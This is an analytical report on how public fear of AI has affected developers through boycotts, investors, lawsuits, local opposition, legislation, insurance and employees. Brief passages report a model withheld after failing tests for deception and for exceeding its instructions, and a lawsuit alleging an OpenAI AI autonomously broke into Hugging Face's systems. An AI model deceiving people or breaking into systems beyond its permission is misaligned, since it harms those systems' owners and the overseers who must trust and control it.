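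The campaign took off on Friday, February 27, when OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic had refused to agree that the military could use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded to the refusal by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

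Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) gives figures for US phones from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday from the day before. New downloads fell 13% that day and another 5% on Sunday. Downloads of Claude rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, making it the most popular iPhone app in the country. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store grew by 775%.

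Customers clearly reacted quickly. But we can't tell from these percentages how many people left, since a fourfold increase from a small number may still be small, and deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription. The campaign's totals don't count actual cancellations either. The OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organization's incident monitor, put participation at over 1.5 million people at the start of March. By June, QuitGPT claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel. The later figure is less than half the earlier one, so the two presumably count different things.

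A boycott also has to be very large to stand out, because many subscribers leave anyway. In the Harvard data, the four major providers kept only 20% to 45% of their subscribers for a year.

By June it was hard to see any lasting damage to ChatGPT. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants that month. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, more than twice the share of its nearest rival, Gemini, at 25%. A single survey can't show how much ChatGPT had lost since February.

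Pink, of the polling company Morning Consult, found that active use of Claude rose by 4 percentage points in the four months after January 2026, almost entirely among people with postgraduate degrees or incomes above $100,000. The boycott may have contributed, but so may Claude's strength in programming, since Zou found that it handled a third of users' coding tasks. QuitGPT was still active in June, when Caswell (2026) described it in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* as a youth-led movement worried about OpenAI's power and ambitions.

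OpenAI responded to the backlash. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and announced that the company would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The announcement came after the outcry and addressed one of its main complaints, so the outcry probably had some effect. But OpenAI kept the contract, and outsiders cannot easily check what the military does with a model on a classified network. Limiting what one powerful customer can do has some value, but the amendment did not address how OpenAI tests or releases models, so it falls well short of caution in the strict sense.

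### Customers who want less caution

Six months earlier, OpenAI's customers had won a clearer victory, the return of an older and more flattering model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter users less. Many users protested loudly because they missed the older model's warmth, and some had become attached to it. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Adam Raine, whose suicide made the news later that month, had confided in the same model. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available in ChatGPT until February 2026.

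The dispute over GPT-4o involved more than caution and demand. OpenAI also wanted to simplify its product, and people often object when a company takes away software they use routinely. Still, the users who fought hardest to keep GPT-4o wanted the opposite of what a worried public would have asked for, and they included some of the people most exposed to its risks. They were also paying customers, unlike most of the worried public.

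Something similar happened in September 2026, when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly on tests for deception and for exceeding its instructions. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Such promises are easy to make, but developers have reason to take them seriously because the Harvard study found that switching between services spikes around major model releases. A developer that withholds a model gives up a chance to win customers during one of those spikes, and may lose existing customers when a rival releases its next model.

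Yet people who use AI every day also say they want the industry to slow down. In August 2026, Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* asked 1,000 American adults about pausing or slowing AI development so that each release could be evaluated more carefully. Support was 78% among daily users and 72% among adults overall. Among daily users, 72% said a slowdown would increase their trust in the models.

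The people who threatened to leave OpenAI may not be the ones who want a slowdown, and Just Capital's online sample was not random. But one person could easily support a slowdown sincerely and still leave the first company to try one. If only OpenAI slowed down, its customers would have a weaker tool than colleagues who use a rival's, but no customer would fall behind if every developer slowed down.

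### What business buyers want

Business customers have more leverage than individuals and could refuse to buy a model until its developer shows them test results, but there is little public evidence that many do. In June 2026, they were increasingly complaining about price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited a survey by the consulting firm Bain in which 40% of nearly 1,000 companies reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Altman called corporate concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far."

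Buyers also care about what happens to their data. Mowshowitz lists data retention, or how long a supplier keeps what customers send it, among Anthropic's commercial problems with its Fable model. This is a safety demand, and a supplier that meets it may lose some convenience or income. But a company can delete its customers' data promptly and still do too little to find out whether its next model will deceive people.

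Most large companies publish little about the standards they apply to their own use of AI. Just Capital reviewed 1,002 of the largest American companies, a few of which are AI developers themselves. Only 10% had published a policy that explicitly addressed preventing harm, deception or manipulation, and 14% had one that mentioned human oversight. Nearly half had published nothing on any of the nine AI topics in the review. Private contracts may be stricter than public policies, but probably few companies with no stated position on deceptive AI question their suppliers closely about it.

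A reputation for safety may nevertheless help developers win contracts. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that Anthropic's emphasis on safety reassures corporate buyers that its models are less risky than others, but alarms the general public. Gioino adds that no airline would advertise how seriously it takes crashes. But Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, a focus it could have had without any interest in safety.

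Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 is a rough test of whether a reputation for safety keeps customers. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and partly to the quality of OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic was as well known for its concern about safety as it had been in the spring, so that reputation evidently wasn't enough to keep buyers who preferred a rival's product. Buyers may consider a supplier because of its reputation for safety, then choose on price and performance.

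The Pentagon, a very large buyer, punished Anthropic for its restrictions by designating it a supply-chain risk after the company refused the department's terms. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ended, and that other customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. The refusal sent Claude to the top of the app charts, but it could also lose Anthropic more valuable customers.

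### How investors respond

Frontier developers have found it easier to raise money, but they should find it harder if public fear is turning into stigma. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, compares this rise with Anthropic's scores from SaferAI, an independent group that assesses developers' risk management. SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. Investors may not have looked at the scores, or may have decided that the scores didn't affect profits.

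Public hostility appears in what companies tell investors. Before selling shares in the United States, a company must publish a prospectus that lists the main risks to its business, and shareholders may sue if it leaves out something important. Before Anthropic's filing, Gizmodo cited a CNBC report that the company would name public hostility to AI and data centers as a key risk. SpaceX, which also develops AI, did not focus on public sentiment in its prospectus earlier in 2026. Such a disclosure suggests that a company's lawyers take the backlash seriously, but it doesn't commit the company to act on it.

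Anthropic filed its prospectus, which includes more than 90 pages of risks, on October 26. The company told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." As Mills (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, it also said that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. It added that the models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Investors therefore learned that the company could lose money by going too fast or by falling behind. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down how much it would sacrifice for safety, and that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

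Share prices are more direct evidence. Over the weekend of September 12–13, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and the heads of other frontier developers agreed. Altman added that OpenAI would not go public that year, for safety reasons. On Monday, suppliers of chips and other AI hardware lost more than $500 billion in market value, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (樊, 2026, *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元*).

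| Company or index | Fall on September 14, 2026 |
|---|---|
| SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI | 11% |
| SK Hynix, a maker of memory chips | 6.4% |
| ASML, a maker of chipmaking machines | 6% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | nearly 6% |
| Nvidia, a designer of AI chips | 3.3% |

Reuters' *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down* (2026) also connected the falls in Asia with the executives' warnings. The simplest explanation is that slower model development would mean fewer orders for chips. But SoftBank's shareholders also had to consider OpenAI's postponed share sale, and one strategist quoted by 樊 said that rising oil prices and bond yields had already made investors nervous. Others doubted that developers would slow down while their rivals kept spending. One day's prices aren't enough to separate these causes.

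American shares fell again at the end of September, when news broke that OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The Next Investment's *차세대 AI 아스트라 보류 쇼크, AI 안전 불안 반도체주 흔드나?* (2026), from a Korean investment site, attributes the fall to both the decision and worries about interest rates. Neither fall measures what investors thought of a cautious developer, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, but both suggest that investors in related companies expected to lose money from a slowdown. Jackson thinks that OpenAI must have noticed the first bad reaction before it withheld Astra. If so, it can hardly have withheld the model to please investors.

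Selling shares to the public could make that kind of choice harder. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, analysts might judge Anthropic "slow and too safe." Impatient shareholders couldn't outvote Anthropic's founders on most matters, because under the share structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company the founders control will hold 50.1% of those votes. A trust with no financial stake will also generally be able to elect a majority of the board. But shareholders could still sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money while it owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing.

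## Lawmakers, courts and local opposition

Customers and shareholders have so far put little pressure on AI developers to be careful. Lawmakers and courts can apply much more, sometimes without acting, because a company that expects a strict law has a reason to improve before it passes.

### Acting before the law does

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) makes this argument about polluters. In its economic model, consumers would like a stricter law but have to organize to get it, which is expensive. Companies can therefore voluntarily cut pollution just enough that a campaign is no longer worth the expense.

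Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 30. If the industry does nothing, the public campaigns and gains 70 after costs. If the industry volunteers improvements worth slightly more than 70, the law would add less than 30, so the public doesn't campaign. The public ends up about as well off as it would with the law, because it saves the cost of the campaign, but the industry is less restrained than it would be under the law.

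| Cost of a campaign | Voluntary improvement needed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 30 | 70 |
| 80 | 20 |
| More than 100 | None |

Public fear makes campaigns for a law cheaper, because frightened people are easier to recruit, so companies have to volunteer more to prevent one. But if campaigning costs nothing, companies gain nothing by volunteering, because they would have to give up as much as the law would require. If campaigning costs more than the law is worth to the campaigners, the threat isn't credible and companies can ignore it.

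Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using growth in conservation group membership as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely. Companies cut their releases as the threat grew. But membership growth may also have reflected other pressures. Innes and Sam (2008) list several other reasons to cut pollution voluntarily, including fewer inspections, less risk of being sued and protection from boycotts. A company may also want rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. Some cuts may also save money, a possibility Lyon raised in an essay for the Cato Institute.

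The example also treats the industry as a single company. If there are several, each would prefer that the others act voluntarily, since all of them avoid the law if it never passes. A company can also try to defeat the law instead of making it unnecessary, and will if that is cheaper.

Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argued that public voluntary agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. A voluntary agreement can therefore mean either that the threat of law was strong enough to move companies or that there was hardly any threat.

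### Chatbots and minors

The clearest test so far of legal pressure on AI companies is a set of lawsuits against Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October. Two Texas families sued in December, and one alleged that a chatbot had suggested to a teenager that killing parents over limits on screen time was understandable.

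The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI over his death that August. Earlier that month, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. Garcia and Raine's father testified at a Senate hearing a few days later.

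| Date | Company | Change | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Pop-ups pointing to a suicide hotline, and a notice after an hour of use | Garcia's lawsuit, the same day |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | A separate, more restricted model for teenagers | The Texas lawsuit, days earlier |
| August 2025 | Meta | No romantic talk or discussion of self-harm with teenagers, and fewer characters for them | The Reuters report, two weeks earlier |
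| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, with quiet hours and alerts about acute distress | The Raine lawsuit, a month earlier |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | No open-ended conversations for anyone under 18 | More lawsuits, the federal inquiry, a new California law and a Senate bill |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates whether a user is under 18 | Altman had announced it hours before the Senate hearing |
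| January 2026 | Meta | AI characters closed to teenagers until a new version is ready | A trial over child safety in New Mexico, due to start within days |

A lawsuit prompted OpenAI to promise parental controls. The company made the promise on the day Raine's parents sued, three weeks before the hearing, so the senators can't have caused it. They may have hurried the announcement about estimating users' ages.

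Meta first responded to journalists, removing the passages about romantic conversations after Reuters asked about them and before Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. Its later decision to stop teenagers from using the characters is harder to attribute to one source of pressure, because parents had complained for months, regulators were still asking questions and a jury was about to hear the New Mexico case.

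Character.AI made small changes after each of the first two lawsuits but took a year to make a large one. Meanwhile, a federal judge allowed Garcia's suit to proceed, declining at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. When the company announced the ban on open-ended conversations, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill to bar minors from AI companions a day earlier, too late to have prompted the ban. But the company could see that something like it was coming, which is close to the situation Maxwell and colleagues describe.

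The ban also comes closest to caution in the strict sense. Character.AI lost users, although it said minors made up less than a tenth of its audience, and outsiders could check whether the ban worked. In December 2025, reporters for the television program *60 Minutes* found that they could easily lie about their age and reach the adult version.

OpenAI's controls had similar gaps. A Washington Post columnist got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. An alert about a dangerous conversation took roughly a day to arrive. That autumn the advocacy group Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists tested the main chatbots on teen accounts, with parental controls on where available. They judged all the chatbots unsafe for mental health support, partly because the chatbots missed warning signs in long conversations. Both tests took place in the first months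 after the changes, and the companies may have closed some of the gaps since.

Public fear seems to explain only part of this. Grieving parents could have sued even if the public had been relaxed about AI, and the companies would still have had reason to worry about a jury. In January 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle several of the families' cases, as did Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders. But newspapers put the deaths on their front pages because readers cared, and senators from both parties competed to sponsor bills. Without public alarm, Character.AI might well have done no more than improve its hotline notice.

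### Opposition to data centers

Local opponents of data centers have stopped more projects than any other group angry about AI. Data Center Watch, which tracks local disputes, counted $18 billion worth of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed over the two years to March 2025. It then counted $98 billion blocked or delayed in roughly the next three months. The news site Heatmap found that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 25 projects in 2025, four times as many as in 2024.

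The dollar figures probably overstate the effect, because they include projects that companies built later or somewhere else. In August 2025, for example, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data center that would have needed a lot of water. The developer continued with the project outside the city and switched the design to air cooling.

By the autumn of 2026 the issue had spread to national politics. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) describes voters of both parties as alarmed about data centers' effects on farmland, water and electricity bills. President Trump still supported data centers, while candidates of both parties were distancing themselves from them.

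Companies have made concessions. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centers wouldn't raise other customers' bills, to replace more water than it uses and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. Anthropic made a similar promise about electricity the next month. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants "community compacts" with towns where the company builds, and says its investment in Louisiana supported $50,000 bonuses for teachers. Platformer, a technology newsletter, contrasts this with a New York Times account of the Louisiana deal. According to the Times, the deal involved dozens of nondisclosure agreements and up to $10 billion in sales tax breaks, and state officials unveiled it before holding any public meetings.

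Guarantees about jobs, water and power do not count as caution about models, even when they are expensive for the company and residents can check them. If opponents blocked enough projects, they could slow AI development by making computing power scarce. But a developer short of computing power would have to choose between testing its models and training the next one, and might cut the testing.

### American law in December 2026

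No federal law yet regulates frontier models as such, but some states have laws that do. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required safety precautions and let the state sue over catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it after OpenAI, Google and Meta objected. In 2025 the state enacted a milder law, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, meaning their own rules for handling dangerous test results. New York passed a similar law. The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

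The administration's policy began as voluntary. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on June 2, Trump refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directs agencies to protect government systems against attacks that use AI and to work with companies on security.

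In practice, the White House has gained some control over releases, and has asked OpenAI to stagger one. *Government control of AI has begun*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes how the White House intervened over Anthropic's Mythos model without any specific legal power to block it. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have worsened its already poor relationship with the administration. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration hasn't published the framework behind it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. This system may well make developers more careful. But officials seem to have acted because of what the model could do to national security, and there is little sign that polls influenced them much.

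Trump has resisted going further. In September 2026, the day after Amodei said the industry should slow development, Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said that "whoever wins with AI wins." He added that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, also rejected a moratorium, warning that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China" (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*).

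Two weeks later Trump announced an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model does what its makers intend), hire outside auditors and have a board committee review their progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes him as also describing the agreement as a way for the companies to "self-police".

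In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum standards for those controls by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An independent audit could let outsiders check whether the companies keep their promises, if the auditors see enough and publish what they find. For now the agreement looks more like the weak tool in Lyon's paper than a concession to a credible threat, since the president who arranged it was also the main obstacle to a law.

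Congress worked on many AI bills but made little progress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) presented Hawley and Blumenthal's push for a Senate vote on their own AI bill as a response to public alarm. John Kennedy had a bill for an AI "kill switch" and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of it to advance.

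*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that were under consideration by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organizations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
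| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organizations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would affect development most directly. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, and the regulator could require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait at the current pace of progress.

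The politics around the FRONTIER Act shifted within a few months. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original bill in July, with Trahan as a cosponsor, to set uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, and this change lost Republican support. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised bill, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer among the three proposals.

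Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but to enact a law they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) named the president's opposition as an obstacle in September. So a developer has little reason to expect a strict federal law before 2029, and more reason to worry about the states and the next president. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll commissioned by their newsletter, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

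### Spending against regulation

Much of the industry has responded to the prospect of regulation by trying to elect people who would vote against it. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier AI law and was running for Congress. One advertisement attacked him over an earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, perhaps because the ad's makers thought voters would dislike that job more than a law regulating AI.

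Meta created four political action committees to fight state regulation of AI and planned to spend $65 million in 2026, according to Platformer. That is less than 1% of the largest estimate of its tax breaks for the Louisiana data center. If $65 million can delay a law that would force a company to hold back models for months, only an unusually conscientious company would hold them back instead of spending the money.

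In the pollution example, such spending makes a campaign for regulation more expensive, so companies need to do less voluntarily. Public fear can therefore lead to more lobbying without more caution. The spending is decent evidence that the industry takes public opinion seriously, because a company that thought voters would never care about AI would not need to spend the money.

Developers don't all spend on the same side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The donation fits two explanations. A law that binds every developer would let Anthropic be more careful without losing customers to a careless rival. It might also suit an established company to have rules that smaller competitors find hard to meet, a motive on Innes and Sam's list.

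### What insurers could add

Litigation may make developers careful even if Congress does nothing. Duball notes that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims." OpenAI faces a class action because its AI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is responsible even though the AI acted autonomously.

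Lawsuits are a weak deterrent against accidents that cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth 100 has a 1% chance of causing damage of 1,000. The expected damage is 10, but the company's own expected loss is only 1. A precaution that costs 3 and halves the risk would save society 5 and the company 0.5, so the company skips it.

An insurer that covered the whole 1,000 would have to charge a premium of about 10. If it cut the premium to 5 for companies that take the precaution, the precaution would pay for itself. But few companies would voluntarily pay 10 to remove an expected loss of 1, which is the main argument for making the insurance compulsory.

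Insurance can also make companies careless, because somebody else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the answer, but the company didn't fund the research.

Trout first argues that an insurer can make companies more careful only if they are taking too little care to begin with. Companies are more likely to take too little care over harm to outsiders than over harm to customers, who can leave. They are also more likely to do so over catastrophes, which they may be unable to pay for and which overconfident founders tend to dismiss.

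Second, the insurer must be able and willing to make its customers safer. It can inspect them, charge careful ones less, make them pay part of any loss, or refuse to cover those that ignore its standards. Some insurers have also paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. The boiler insurers of the late nineteenth century are the classic success. They employed engineers to inspect boilers and refused to insure dangerous ones. Inspectors could recognize a bad boiler, and insurers learned from each explosion.

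Other insurers have done little for safety or made matters worse. Some charged too little to win business from competitors, and others encouraged customers to comply only on paper or hide information that could be used against them in court. Insurers of frontier AI would face the same temptations. They also have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and the models change every few months.

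Trout therefore doubts that the market will produce useful insurance for frontier AI by itself. Trout proposes a narrow legal requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and leads the few major developers to form a single specialized insurer, ideally one they own together. Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch the others, and no rival insurer could attract them with lower standards. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through an insurer owned by one company, since that company would just be insuring itself.

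Public fear could raise such an insurer's premiums through the courts, because angry juries award more money. Developers would also have to pay the premium every year, including years when news coverage has faded. But requiring the insurance would take a law, and the bill would face the same Congress and political spending as every other AI bill.

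## What the people who build AI think and do

If public fear reached a developer's employees, it could change a model much sooner than it could through lawmakers, juries or customers. Employees see the test results first and can refuse to do the work, while the other groups influence the developer from outside, usually after it has released something.

Surveys of people who build AI often don't distinguish between whether they share the public's fears, whether they know what the public fears, and whether those fears change their work. An engineer may worry about deepfakes as much as anyone and still release an image generator. Surveys give fairly good evidence about whether builders share the public's fears, but only hints about what they know of public opinion. They give almost no evidence about whether public fear changes anyone's work, so that evidence has to come from what employees have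 done.

### Which fears builders share

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers. In June and July 2024, the University College London team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive and analyzed 4,260 completed questionnaires. About three quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organizations. The team compared their answers with those from a 2023 survey of the British public.

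| View | AI researchers | British public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI won't have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

Researchers were far more optimistic than the public about the benefits, but the two groups mostly agreed about the harms. Choosing from a list, both most often picked disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

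Respondents also answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, which O'Donovan and colleagues take as a sign that most researchers see AI as a normal technology.

That figure depends on how the team sorted the answers. It counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety problems (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, since some answers fell into more than one category. The results also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers for probabilities, the median answer for extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that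 such questions treat researchers as forecasters. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake news. Both surveys are old for this field, and neither is mainly about people at frontier developers.

Anthropic has published a more recent comparison that does cover such people. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues put mostly the same questions to the company's staff and to American adults (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). The samples were 1,334 employees from every department, roughly a quarter of the company, and 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel (박, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 2026). In one set of questions, respondents estimated when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing emails to making a Nobel-level discovery.

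| Expectation for 2030 | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own work that AI can do | 75% | 28% (workers only) |
| AI can do at least 80% of their own work | Over half | 5% (workers only) |

The gap between the public and the staff may be slightly misleading, because the public could answer "don't know" while the staff could only skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know," depending on the question, and the analysis excluded those answers.

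People can expect rapid progress without fearing it, but in both groups, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The relationship was about equally strong in each. Compared with other people, Anthropic's employees expect AI to take over far more of their own work, so they probably share the public's fear about jobs and may hold it more strongly. They can also see the effect on jobs starting at their own company, where entry-level positions fell from 27% to 9% of technical hiring, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026).

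### Whether builders know what the public fears

Anthropic, at least, has data on what the public fears about AI. It polled nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and the most common fear in every state was that people would lose their jobs to AI. 64% of Americans had this fear, and 56% feared becoming mentally dependent on AI. But it's possible that few of Anthropic's engineers have read the results.

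In the University College London survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Many industry researchers must therefore know that the public is afraid, though they may not know what it is afraid of. About 5% of all the researchers named the public's misunderstanding of AI as their greatest worry. One complained that people either overhype AI or see it "as an evil in and of itself."

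Builders who know about public fear may decide that it is mistaken. O'Donovan and colleagues compared only what each group believed. A better test would ask builders to guess what worries the public and compare their guesses with a poll.

### What stops engineers from acting on a concern

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in AI development roles in 43 countries and found that their familiarity with AI ethics varied. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, engineers understand the risks, but their workplace culture keeps them from acting. The Manchester researchers plan to test this in a larger survey.

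For a study published in 2023, Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 AI ethics practitioners, many of whom worked or had worked at technology companies. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the results, companies often released products despite ethical concerns because they wanted regular releases to attract investment and stay ahead of competitors. Some companies also kept their responsible-AI teams apart from the people doing the main work.

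Engineers who do object may have to hide part of their reason. Kapoor told LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, that "being anti-AI is often perceived as being anti-business," so he raises specific problems, such as cost, maintenance and trust, and avoids emotional language. An objection like his may well succeed, but the minutes of the meeting would not show whether public fear contributed to it.

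Most of the people in these studies probably don't work for frontier developers. Leading researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic are much harder to replace than ordinary engineers, and newspapers are much more likely to respond to them.

### Leaving and speaking out

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, according to former employees cited in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Some of those employees also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Amodei. The departures removed cautious people from OpenAI and added a competitor, and in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, more competitors usually mean more danger.

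Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a widely shared post that made headlines around the world, he accused the leading developers of racing recklessly toward superintelligence. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a wave of high-profile resignations but names only Coxon, so it is hard to tell how many people left over safety.

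Public fear probably helped Coxon's warning spread. But resigning also removes someone from the company who might have objected to the next release. Former employees and others familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. More departures like Coxon's would make that culture harder to keep.

Former employees can also have good reasons to keep quiet. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* describes an open letter from June 2024, which said that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns. A few weeks earlier, Vox had revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their shares if they criticized the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms. This is one of the clearer cases of publicity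 changing conditions inside a developer. It reduced the financial risk of speaking out, though it did not make any model safer. California's 2025 law on frontier AI added legal protection for some employees who report catastrophic risks.

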